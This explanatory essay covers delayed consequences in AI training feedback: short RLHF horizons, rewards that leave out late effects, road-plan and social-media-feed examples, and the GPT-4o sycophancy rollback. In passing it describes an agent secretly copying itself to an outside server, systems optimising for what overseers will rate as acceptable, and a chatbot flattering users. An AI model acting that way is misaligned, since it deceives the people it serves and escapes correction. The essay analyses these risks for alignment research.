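# Judging AI Actions Whose Consequences Appear After the Feedback Is Given

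## Why the timing of feedback matters for judging AI systems

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score usually arrives within seconds, or at most days, but the consequences of the work can take much longer to appear. New software may fail only when its number of users doubles, and a public policy may run for years before anyone can tell whether it did any good. Anyone who scores such work early has to guess at some of its consequences. This matters little for playing games and solving equations, but developers also want AI systems to write plans, run projects and advise on decisions, whose value depends mostly on what happens afterwards.

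### Basic terms

The *reward* is the number or rating that makes a behaviour more or less likely in training. The *evaluator* is the person, AI model or fixed procedure that judges the work. Barber and Denain, writing in the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, asked 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers how this works in practice. A model receives a task and a set of actions it can take, such as running code or clicking buttons. It attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. The evaluator is typically automatic, either a unit test (a small program that checks whether another program behaves correctly) or a language model that follows a scoring guide. Training then uses the scored attempts to change the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour.

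An *episode* is one run of a task during training, over which the model earns its reward. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, gives one play of a game and one trip through a maze as examples. For language models, an episode can be very short. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and its predictions serve as the reward. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one prompt and one answer are a complete episode in RLHF.

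The *horizon* is how far ahead something reaches. In the formal version, a system that acts over T steps learns to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … + γ^(T−1)·r_(T−1)

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. T is the horizon. In RLHF, Lambert notes, T is often 1, and the whole sum shrinks to the rating of a single answer. Actions and forecasts have horizons too, and these can differ enormously from the horizon of the training: a model can write a ten-year plan in an episode with T = 1.

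An *outcome reward* depends on the observed results of an action, but machine learning papers often use the term more loosely. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) use "outcome-based" feedback to mean checking the final answer to a maths problem rather than each step of the reasoning. They recommend it where "a reliable and complete evaluation metric is available". Using the same word for both makes it easy to miss that a final answer exists as soon as the model writes it, while the outcome of a public policy comes later.

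### Three dates

Suppose a city asks an AI system for a ten-year road maintenance plan. The plan lists the streets to resurface each year and divides a fixed budget between cheap preventive work, such as sealing cracks and clearing drains, and expensive rebuilding. Officials read and rate the draft within a week, and the developer uses their rating as the reward.

On the action date, the system delivers the plan. On the judgment date, up to a week later, the officials rate it. The effect date is a range of dates covering the next ten years and beyond, provided the city follows the plan. Suppose the plan spends heavily on resurfacing the centre and postpones drainage work on the outskirts. In year two, the centre looks better and nobody complains. By year seven, water has got under the outer streets, and the city has to rebuild them at several times the price of the postponed work. The rebuilding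 bill is a *late effect*, a consequence that appears only after the reward. The officials were not careless in missing it, since it did not exist when they rated the plan.

This problem arises when feedback is given before an action's effect appears; a delay between the action and its effect is not enough to cause it. In the board game Go, the value of a move may become clear only a hundred moves later, but the reward is given after the game ends, so it reflects the result. Researchers call the task of tracing a result back to the actions that produced it *credit assignment*. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) leave this task to the learning algorithm, so the user only has to evaluate the result. Credit assignment can be hard, but the algorithm has a result to work from. With the road plan, the reward is given before the result is known,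 so the algorithm has only the officials' opinion to trace back.

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a smaller-scale version of this problem in everyday chatbot use, where developers often collect ratings before users have acted on an answer, checked it or experienced its consequences. They built a browser extension that asks for a rating after a conversation and again when it detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. Eight people used it for two weeks. Of 182 recorded conversations, 71 received a second rating, and when people revised their trust in an answer, they mostly revised it downward. The study shows that a rating can depend on when it is collected, but the sample is far too small to estimate how often this happens in general, and a booking confirmation does not prove that the chat led to the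 booking.

Probably little AI training so far involves consequences years away. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an Anthropic researcher wrote that developers did little training on long-term goals in the real world, though the field was clearly moving in that direction. Several people who spoke to Barber and Denain also expected longer tasks, by which they meant tasks with many steps, such as work across several browser tabs. Progress on tasks with many steps does not automatically bring progress on tasks with distant consequences, because an agent can take thousands of steps in an afternoon, and a single step can have effects for a decade.

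### The claim that evaluation is easier than generation

Many people who work on AI alignment (making AI systems act as their developers and users intend) think judging work is generally easier than producing it. If so, people could supervise systems that outperform them, much as a football fan can tell who is winning without being able to play. Jan Leike, who has worked on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic, is the best-known advocate of this view.

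In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) asked his audience to imagine a language model that writes an entire code base. Human reviewers would miss many of the subtle bugs. If a second model points to one line and names an input on which that line does the wrong thing, the reviewer only has to check that case, which is much easier than finding the bug unaided. Leike called it a "really general principle" that evaluation is easier than generation, and cited competitive sport and smartphones as further examples. Buyers can tell which phone they prefer, even though they could not build one.

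The principle that judging a task is easier than doing it matters because it suggests a way to keep judging AI systems as their tasks get harder. Leike expected RLHF to start failing once tasks are too hard for people to judge reliably. His remedy is to train an assistant on tasks that people can judge, use that assistant to help judge harder tasks, and repeat. Leike and colleagues had proposed this method in 2018, calling it *recursive reward modeling*. It depends on the principle because each round works only if judging with help is easier than doing the task.

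Both theory and practice give some support to the idea that checking work is easier than producing it. With known methods, finding a round trip that visits every town on a road map exactly once can take exponentially long, while checking a proposed trip takes moments. Most computer scientists believe that a large class of problems is likewise harder to solve than to check. In practice, Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, reports that a model's critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone. He also cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. By his estimate, a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet reviewing committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This is evidence that quick judgments contain information, but it is weaker evidence about consequences, since the committees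 read the same paper at about the same time. Leike limits his conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into the conference, and leaves open whether such papers advance knowledge, which takes years to find out.

A broader version of the argument, made in 2024, holds that the ability to judge outcomes generalises further than the ability to act. On this view, as AI systems become more capable, their sense of which situations are good should hold up in unfamiliar settings at least as well as their skill in bringing those situations about. One reason is that the component that scores answers is often a small addition to a large language model and works reasonably well without much effort from its developers, although it draws on everything the large model has already learned. Another is that a judge can treat anything uncertain as bad, while an agent that has to act must strike a difficult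 balance between exploring and playing safe. Young children also know what they want long before they can get it, which seems to fit the pattern.

Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, connects ease of judging to ease of training. His "verifier's law" holds that the more easily an evaluator can check solutions to a task, the more easily developers can train AI to do it. He lists five conditions:

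- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- An evaluator can verify a solution within seconds.
- An evaluator can verify many solutions at once.
- The verification tracks the real quality of the solution closely, with little noise.
- The evaluator can rank solutions by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them.

The road plan might meet the condition on agreement if the city settled on a measure of cost and the state of the roads. It badly fails the condition on speed, because verification takes ten years. It also fails the condition on number, since a city has one road network and can follow only one plan at a time. The signal is noisy too, because a run of hard winters could ruin the roads even under a good plan. Wei gives a similar example, a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to verify. He also observes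 that preparation can make checking easier, for instance with an answer key for a maths problem or thorough tests for a program, but nobody can write an answer key for the road plan until the roads have aged.

For many kinds of work, the claim is plausible enough to serve as a starting point. Leike grants exceptions such as encryption, and *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that the balance is now reversing for coding agents.

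### The step at which delay matters

A person can check a finished sudoku by comparing each row, column and block with a rule, because everything the check requires is on the page. A reviewer can likewise examine Leike's bug, because the faulty line is already in the code. Officials can inspect part of the road plan this way by adding up the yearly costs, looking for a street that appears twice, and seeing whether every district gets something. But they want to know whether the roads will be in good condition at an acceptable price, which they have to predict.

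Let x be the plan, w(x) the condition of the roads and the city's finances after ten years of following it, and V(w) the officials' judgment of how good a given condition is. In year ten, the officials could drive around, read the accounts and arrive at V(w(x)) fairly easily. In the week of the rating, w(x) does not exist yet, so they have to rate the plan by V(ŵ(x)), where ŵ(x) is their forecast of w(x). Even if they judge road conditions and finances perfectly, they can still reward the wrong plan because their forecast is wrong.

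Much of the case for easy evaluation concerns V. Leike and colleagues assumed that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". This is very likely true for roads, but it helps little in the week of the rating, because there is no outcome to evaluate yet. The 2024 argument has the same gap. It is fairly easy to judge whether a hypothetical situation would be good and much harder to find a path to it, but the officials need to predict where a given path leads, which is a separate skill.

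Leike and colleagues list delayed effects among the reasons people may be unable to evaluate an outcome directly, giving the example of a new gene in an existing ecosystem. They also list machine code and complex corporate networks, and propose AI assistance for all of these. But the cases don't seem so alike, because an assistant can explain machine code that already exists, whereas it would have to forecast the effects on the ecosystem. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) discuss tasks closer to the road plan, such as setting economic policy and designing a transit system. They write that a person might judge economic policy by several years of growth, but that such feedback is "very slow to learn from". They add that in practice developers often settle for a short-term measure that correlates with what they want.

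Leike's own statements leave room for doubt here. When asked about harder levels of evaluation in the 2023 talk, he wondered whether society has a good system for recognising good economic policy, and answered, "I don't know." In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he says that how much easier evaluation remains without feedback from the real world, for example when a reviewer may not run the code, is an important open question. His plan partly avoids the problem, since he wants AI systems to do alignment research and thinks people need not supervise that work by its long-term results. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike reports that people can still read and understand what the models produce, but that his team made little progress in 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", where good judgments are difficult to pin down. Understanding would not be enough to judge the road plan,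 because an official could follow every line of it without knowing that the outer streets will fail in year seven.

Does an evaluator still have an advantage over the AI system when the outcome being judged has not happened yet? The officials may, because the system that drafted the plan could not observe year seven either, and a reader sometimes notices problems that the writer missed.

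## What a reward given at the end of an episode leaves out

The officials who rate the road plan can try to forecast year seven, but many training rewards contain no forecast and record only what has happened by the end of the episode. To isolate what such a reward leaves out, we can assume that it counts every effect that has appeared by then at its true value, and counts nothing else.

### Early and late effects

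Let v_t be the value of the effects that appear at step t, and let the episode end at T. The total value of an action is then

V = (v₀ + v₁ + … + v_(T−1)) + (v_T + v_(T+1) + …) = E + L

where E is the value of the early effects and L the value of the late ones. The reward is E, a truncated version of the total.

Training typically strengthens actions whose reward is above average and weakens the others. That reward depends only on early effects, so if a plan's late effects were a hundred times worse, its reward and the resulting changes to the model's weights would be the same. Late effects can influence training only indirectly, by tending to accompany good or bad early effects.

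Suppose the city can either resurface the centre and postpone the drains (plan A) or do the drains first (plan B).

| | Value before T | Value after T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −30 | −20 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 12 |

Plan A earns a reward of 10 and plan B earns 7, but B's total value is higher by 32. If the model proposes A with probability p, its expected reward is 7 + 3p and its expected total value is 12 − 32p. An untrained model that proposes each plan half the time averages a reward of 8.5 and a total value of −4. Once training has raised p to 0.99, the average reward is 9.97 and the average total value is about −19.7. The developer can observe only the reward, so the model would appear to improve steadily.

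The ranking reverses like this only when the late difference between the plans favors the opposite plan from the early difference and is larger. Here A is ahead by 3 before T and behind by 35 afterwards. If A's late effects were worth 3 instead of −30, A would lose only 2 to B after T. Its total would then be 13 to B's 12, and the ranking based on the reward would be correct.

### Discounting inside an episode

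Discounting can make a late effect count for almost nothing, even when the episode is long enough to include it. The discount factor γ multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, so at γ = 0.99 an effect 500 steps away is multiplied by about 0.007. If the values in the table's second column arrive at step 500 of a longer episode, A's −30 counts as only about −0.2, and A still has the higher total, about 9.8 to 7.0.

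Developers can fix this by changing γ. At γ = 0.999, the weight is about 0.61, A scores about −8 and B scores about 10. The change may make learning slower and noisier. It works only for effects the algorithm has measured, and the algorithm has no measurements after T, so changing γ does not help with effects that appear later.

### When stronger training does harm

Whether leaving out late effects matters depends on how they vary with early effects across the actions a system could take. If each extra unit of early value comes with an average of b extra units of late value, then raising the reward by one unit changes the total value by an average of 1 + b.

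If late effects agree with early ones, b is positive, and training on early reward improves both. For example, a correct repair to a program works today and will probably work next year. If the two are unrelated, b is zero, and training raises the early value but leaves the late value unchanged on average. If they conflict, b is negative, and stronger optimisation for reward lowers the total only when b is below −1. In the road example, b is about −12. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe the general pattern as using a metric so heavily that "further optimization is ineffective or harmful".

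Optimising a reward can worsen consequences that seem unrelated to it. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the value of a situation depends on many features, a simplified measure covers only some of them, and every feature uses part of a limited budget. In this model, maximising the measure drives every unmeasured feature to its lowest possible value, because cutting those features frees resources for the measured ones.

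Neth's two-feature example can represent early and late value. Let x be the measured feature (early value) and y the unmeasured one (late value), with neither below zero, and let the budget require 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The true value is x + y. Starting from x = 3 and y = 3, the budget has enough slack for x to rise to about 3.58 without reducing y, which improves the total from 6 to about 6.58. Up to this point the two features look unrelated. Beyond it, raising x requires lowering y, and each further gain in x requires a larger reduction in y. At x = 4, a small increase in x lowers y by about four times as much. Maximising x gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of about 4.25, well below the starting total of 6.

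A budget does not always lead to a loss. Neth notes that from a starting point of x = 2 and y = 2, the same process ends at the same 4.25, slightly better than the original 4. The damage depends on how much there was to lose and how far the neglected feature can fall. The theorem also covers only the end point of optimisation, so it gives no estimate of how soon outcomes get worse. Still, road budgets and programmers' hours are limited in much the same way as the budget in the model, so it would be unwise to assume that unmeasured late effects will stay unrelated to reward under heavy training.

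### "What failure looks like"

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, gave an early and influential statement of this worry in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues that machine learning will increase people's ability to "get what we can measure", and that this could lead to a slow catastrophe. For example, someone who wants a voter, Bob, to vote for a candidate, Alice, can try many methods of persuasion and keep what works. This approach suits any goal that is "easily measured over short time periods". But Bob cannot научиться by trial and error whether electing Alice would help create the kind of society he wants.

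Only part of this concerns delay. Christiano also contrasts reducing reported crime with preventing crime, where the measure can be wrong even without a delay. But delay makes a goal hard to measure even when everyone would recognise success if they saw it, as with the roads.

Developers can learn from late effects even if the training algorithm does not. They can watch a deployed system, notice that it neglects drains, and change the reward for the next one. In his post, Christiano expects such corrections to work for a while, but then to become too complex for human reasoning. People would then make them by trial and error as well, guided by another easily taken measure, though perhaps over a longer period. In the notation above, T gets longer and some of L moves into E, but effects after the new T are still left out.

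Christiano does not present the scenario in his post as the most likely future. In the comments, he writes that in his median outcome people solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe. He adds that the failure he has in mind could be hard to see. AI systems might choose actions that they predict will lead to videos people rate as acceptable, and the videos might still look fine after things had gone badly wrong. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, doubts that such a halfway state would last. He thinks people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse damage such as manipulation by feeds that maximise clicks. His objection is reasonable where people can see the damage while they can still repair it.

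### Harm that has to pay off before T

Truncated reward also offers some protection. A system trained only on short episodes has little direct incentive to learn slow schemes for gaining power, because training favours a harmful behaviour only if it increases reward within the episode. Suppose an agent spends twenty steps secretly copying itself to an outside server to gain influence a year later. Those steps bring no reward by the end of the episode and take time from work that would, so training should make the behaviour slightly less likely.

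The argument covers harm that a system does now for a later gain, but not later harm caused by pursuing an early gain. Plan A produces its full gain before T, and the cost of rebuilding comes when the reward can no longer change.

The protection may weaken even for slow schemes. Developers have commercial reasons to train on longer tasks, so T may grow. Gathering resources and keeping options open is useful even in tasks of moderate length, and these habits could carry over to longer plans. A system may also plan further ahead than the period over which it was rewarded, just as a ten-year-old can plan a thirty-year career.

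### Does missing feedback limit competence too?

The child's career plan raises a difficulty for the whole argument. An AI system learns skills as well as aims from feedback. If no reward depends on year seven, the system should struggle to learn how to plan for year seven at all, whether for or against its users' interests. On this view, missing feedback limits capability as much as alignment, so the system would be poor at long-term planning rather than dangerous at it.

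The objection doesn't apply to plan A. To propose A, a system only needs to be good at producing the early 10, so one that knew nothing about drains would readily propose it. If anything, incompetence about late effects makes this kind of harm more likely. The objection is relevant to the fear that an AI system will competently pursue distant aims of its own.

Those who take that fear seriously reply that long-term competence can come from elsewhere. In pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, including histories, audits and memoirs in which people describe plans and their results. Short tasks also exercise many of the skills that long ones need, such as breaking up a problem and checking assumptions, and these skills may generalise. An analogy in Cold Takes' *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* shows how skills can come from somewhere other than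 the selection process. An eight-year-old who owns a company gives several adults a trial at running it and hires whoever seems to do best. One candidate, the "Sycophant", does whatever pleases the child, without regard to long-term consequences. The adults learned their skills before the trial, which only decides who gets the job.

However, pretraining should also teach a model what happens to neglected drains, so the reply also depends on a difference between planning skill and concern for late effects. Short-term reward tends to strengthen general planning skill, because that skill helps to raise E. It strengthens concern for late effects only where they agree with early ones, and weakens it where the two conflict. The best objection is that developers also train models to follow instructions across many kinds of tasks. A general habit of doing what the user asks might extend to long projects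 as readily as planning skill does. If so, a city that asks for lasting roads would get an honest attempt at them.

Evidence from 2026 supports part of the reply about competence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The strongest models had a 50% time horizon of around 50 minutes in early 2025. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours (range 5.3 to 66) for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. By November, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working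 week, and the length of tasks AI could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

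These figures show that AI systems can sustain competent work over many steps. They are much weaker evidence about whether the systems can foresee late effects, because "horizon" here means the amount of human labour in a task. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them on completion, so even a week-long task has its whole result inside the episode, with L close to zero by design. The figures also don't prove that the skill generalised from short tasks, since developers may have trained on long ones too.

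It is unclear whether the trend will continue to tasks that last for years. One reason for hope is that if training works on tasks lasting from one second to one month, it has already covered more than six powers of ten, and two years is only a little over one more. But each tenfold increase in task length need not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR (2026) itself calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because most human projects of that length involve other people and none of its tasks do.

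Results from ordinary work are also weaker than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its systems can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still decide which ideas and results to pursue. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents score 46% on two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task lengths at 80% reliability and finds that estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Messy instructions and missing context could explain much of this gap, even if delayed feedback played no part.

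METR's November update is more relevant because it includes work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, developers find reinforcement learning harder to use when nobody can say exactly what success is, or when success takes a long time to show, as with the choice of a research direction. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits the objection that missing feedback holds back competence, although METR's staff could judge the designs without waiting to see their results. On evaluation design, however, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier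 it rated models "clearly below the bar". A lack of quick, automatic feedback seems to slow the development of this kind of competence but not prevent it.

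## Recommender systems and chatbots trained on immediate reactions

Social media companies trained software on quick feedback at enormous scale years before anyone trained a chatbot that way. Their *recommender systems* choose which posts or videos each person sees and in what order. Most large platforms rank mainly by predicted *engagement*, meaning actions such as clicking, replying or watching. People have used these feeds long enough that researchers can look for late effects directly.

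### How an engagement-based feed works

When someone opens a social media app, the system gathers candidate posts from accounts the person follows and often from strangers. A model trained on past behaviour predicts how the person would react to each post. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results to score each post, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Whatever the person does next becomes training data for later predictions.

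The predicted reactions are quick. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten of them, including replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

Suppose a company scores posts by predicted reactions, giving a reply a weight of 10, a long look 5 and a like 1. One user, Dana, has a 5% chance of replying to an argument about immigration, a 10% chance of taking a long look at it and a 2% chance of liking it, so the argument scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.02 = 1.02. A friend's holiday photo, with chances of 1%, 2% and 30%, scores 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5. Dana sees the argument first, replies, and reads the answers until one in the morning. The next day she is tired and regrets how she spent the evening. Over the winter she comes to dislike people who vote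 the other way, and in spring she deletes her account.

The score includes none of these consequences. The late-night reading even counts in favour of showing Dana the argument, because the model learns from it that she lingers on such posts. After she leaves, she produces no more data, and the model keeps learning from the people who stayed.

Companies also take slower measurements. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Companies typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. They also set team goals over 6 to 12 months, comparing users who received the new features with a *holdout group* that did not. In the previous section's notation, T is minutes for the score, a week or two for a launch decision and up to a year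 for a team's goals.

### When people watch more than they want to

Engagement can be a poor guide to what is good for people even when the consequences are not delayed. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may want more, or may hope the host will take it away. To show that the problem can arise without greed, they assume the platform only wants its users to be happy but can observe only their behaviour.

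In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side, and the considered side defines what is good for the user. Four quantities describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to the considered side while its interest lasts.
- W is the value of what the person could be doing instead.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the considered side is still interested.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive side, so that the person moves on to the next item without deciding to.

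The considered side wants 1/(1−q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the person may stay hooked for another p/(1−p) items on average, which give no value and cost W each. The expected number of items N and the expected benefit U are therefore

N = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

U = (v − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

provided U is not negative. If it would be, the person stays away and both are zero. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give the following.

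| Content | q | p | Items viewed (N) | Benefit (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Somewhat harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Much harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

A session of ten items can mean a benefit of 10 or no benefit, and the platform cannot tell which from session length. If the platform makes the content slightly harder to put down, the person quits abruptly, and session length drops from ten items to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why heavy users sometimes delete their accounts without warning. If content that is harder to put down is also more valuable, though, engagement and benefit can rise together up to a point and then diverge.

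The loss in this model happens during the session, so a platform that could measure benefit could detect the loss without waiting. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how they feel about their sessions, and counting how many people visit as well as how long they stay. A platform could also suggest a break during the session. People who are still interested will carry on, while many who were only hooked will leave.

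The model assumes that people can estimate what a visit is worth to them overall, which is harder when the effects are delayed. Dana might not connect her tiredness with her phone. She would then keep coming back, and the platform would not get even the late warning of her quitting.

### What experiments on feeds have found

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking matched what people said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order.

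The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much the ratings vary), and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24 SD. They also left readers feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17 SD. Overall, readers wanted to see the algorithm's choices very slightly more (0.06 SD), but they wanted to see the political ones less (0.18 SD).

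Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the tweets by what people said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Asking people what they want has its own drawback, at least when the pool is only about twenty tweets. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 US users and likewise traced the mismatch between feed and values to tensions within engagement itself.

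These ratings record how people felt just after reading. To find lasting effects, researchers have to change the feed and wait. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which a browser extension moved hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 participants. After ten days, their feelings about the other party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale.

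A much longer experiment found a similarly small effect. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. The alternatives favoured posts such as civil discussion or news from credible sources. On average, they reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations (SD). The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, about as much as it has grown in the US every two and a half years on average. Well-being did not change detectably, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 SD).

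The alternative feeds cut use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but raised use of X by 0.32 minutes. The result for X suggests that a less divisive feed need not reduce the time users spend on a platform. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so it left phone use unchanged, and changing every user's feed could have a larger effect.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing that a feed algorithm's effects last after it is switched off. In 2023 the researchers paid 4,965 US users to spend about seven weeks on either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (SD) and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. Among people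 who had been using the algorithm, switching it off had no comparable effect on opinions. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off.

Whether that shift counts as harm depends on one's politics, but the score doesn't measure it either way. A test can also miss an effect that has already built up. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one and found no effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the study would have found this if the algorithm had already had a lasting influence on users. Their evidence of such an influence is incomplete, because people who had already chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that matter. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on well-being or on hostility between parties, in either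 direction.

Null results like these are common. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its ranking and found no difference in general well-being between users who got the change and a six-month holdout group. These results are fairly strong evidence that ranking changes don't make the average user much unhappier within months. They are weaker evidence about people at particular risk, because a 1% average change could be a 10% change for a tenth of users. Diet videos, for example, may be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. Experiments on individual users also miss changes in what publishers write to suit the algorithm.

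Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments with a stronger intervention, which induced people to stop using social media altogether. Afterwards, they did not seem less happy, and some seemed happier. This fits the model in which people watch more than they want to. But people who leave a platform also lose its advertising, messages from friends and the habit of checking a phone, so we can't tell from these experiments how much the ranking contributed.

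### When early and late results disagree

The clearest evidence that a short test can mislead comes from business measures that companies have tracked for years. Facebook removed some quality terms, such as penalties for clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. Cunningham and colleagues report that after a month these users were more active by most measures, with views of posts up by about 0.4%, but after two years they were less active than other users. A two-week launch test would probably have favoured the version that eventually reduced activity.

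YouTube found a similar reversal when it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time had fallen 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group.

Despite these cases, ranking by engagement seems to increase later use as well as immediate use for most users. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed from 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Switching users to a chronological feed for three months in 2020 reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Several platforms told the workshop that such losses last for months or years. Later use measures only behaviour, though, and Dana could use the app every day for two years and be worse off throughout.

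### The 2026 court cases

Lawsuits can cover a longer period than any of these experiments. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had been negligent in designing or running their platforms. Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that the jury considered each company's negligence a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff, a young woman. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with her on every question, according to Good Morning America, and she was awarded $6 million in total.

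Meta responded that teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app" (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

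In August, Meta agreed to pay a much larger sum, $17 billion, and strengthen child safety measures to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Thousands of other lawsuits were still pending at the end of October.

One jury found these designs responsible for harm to one person. That verdict is not evidence of how often such harm occurs, and a settlement does not establish cause. The cases also concern features other than ranking, such as autoplay and endless scrolling. They are better evidence of how long the delay can be. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) describes an 18-year-old plaintiff who says she started on YouTube as early as age 3 and on other platforms at around 9. She settled with Meta in October 2026, about nine years after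 she began using those other platforms. A six-month experiment would have covered a small fraction of that time.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Chatbot developers can train on quick reactions too. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably *sycophantic*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday the 27th, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

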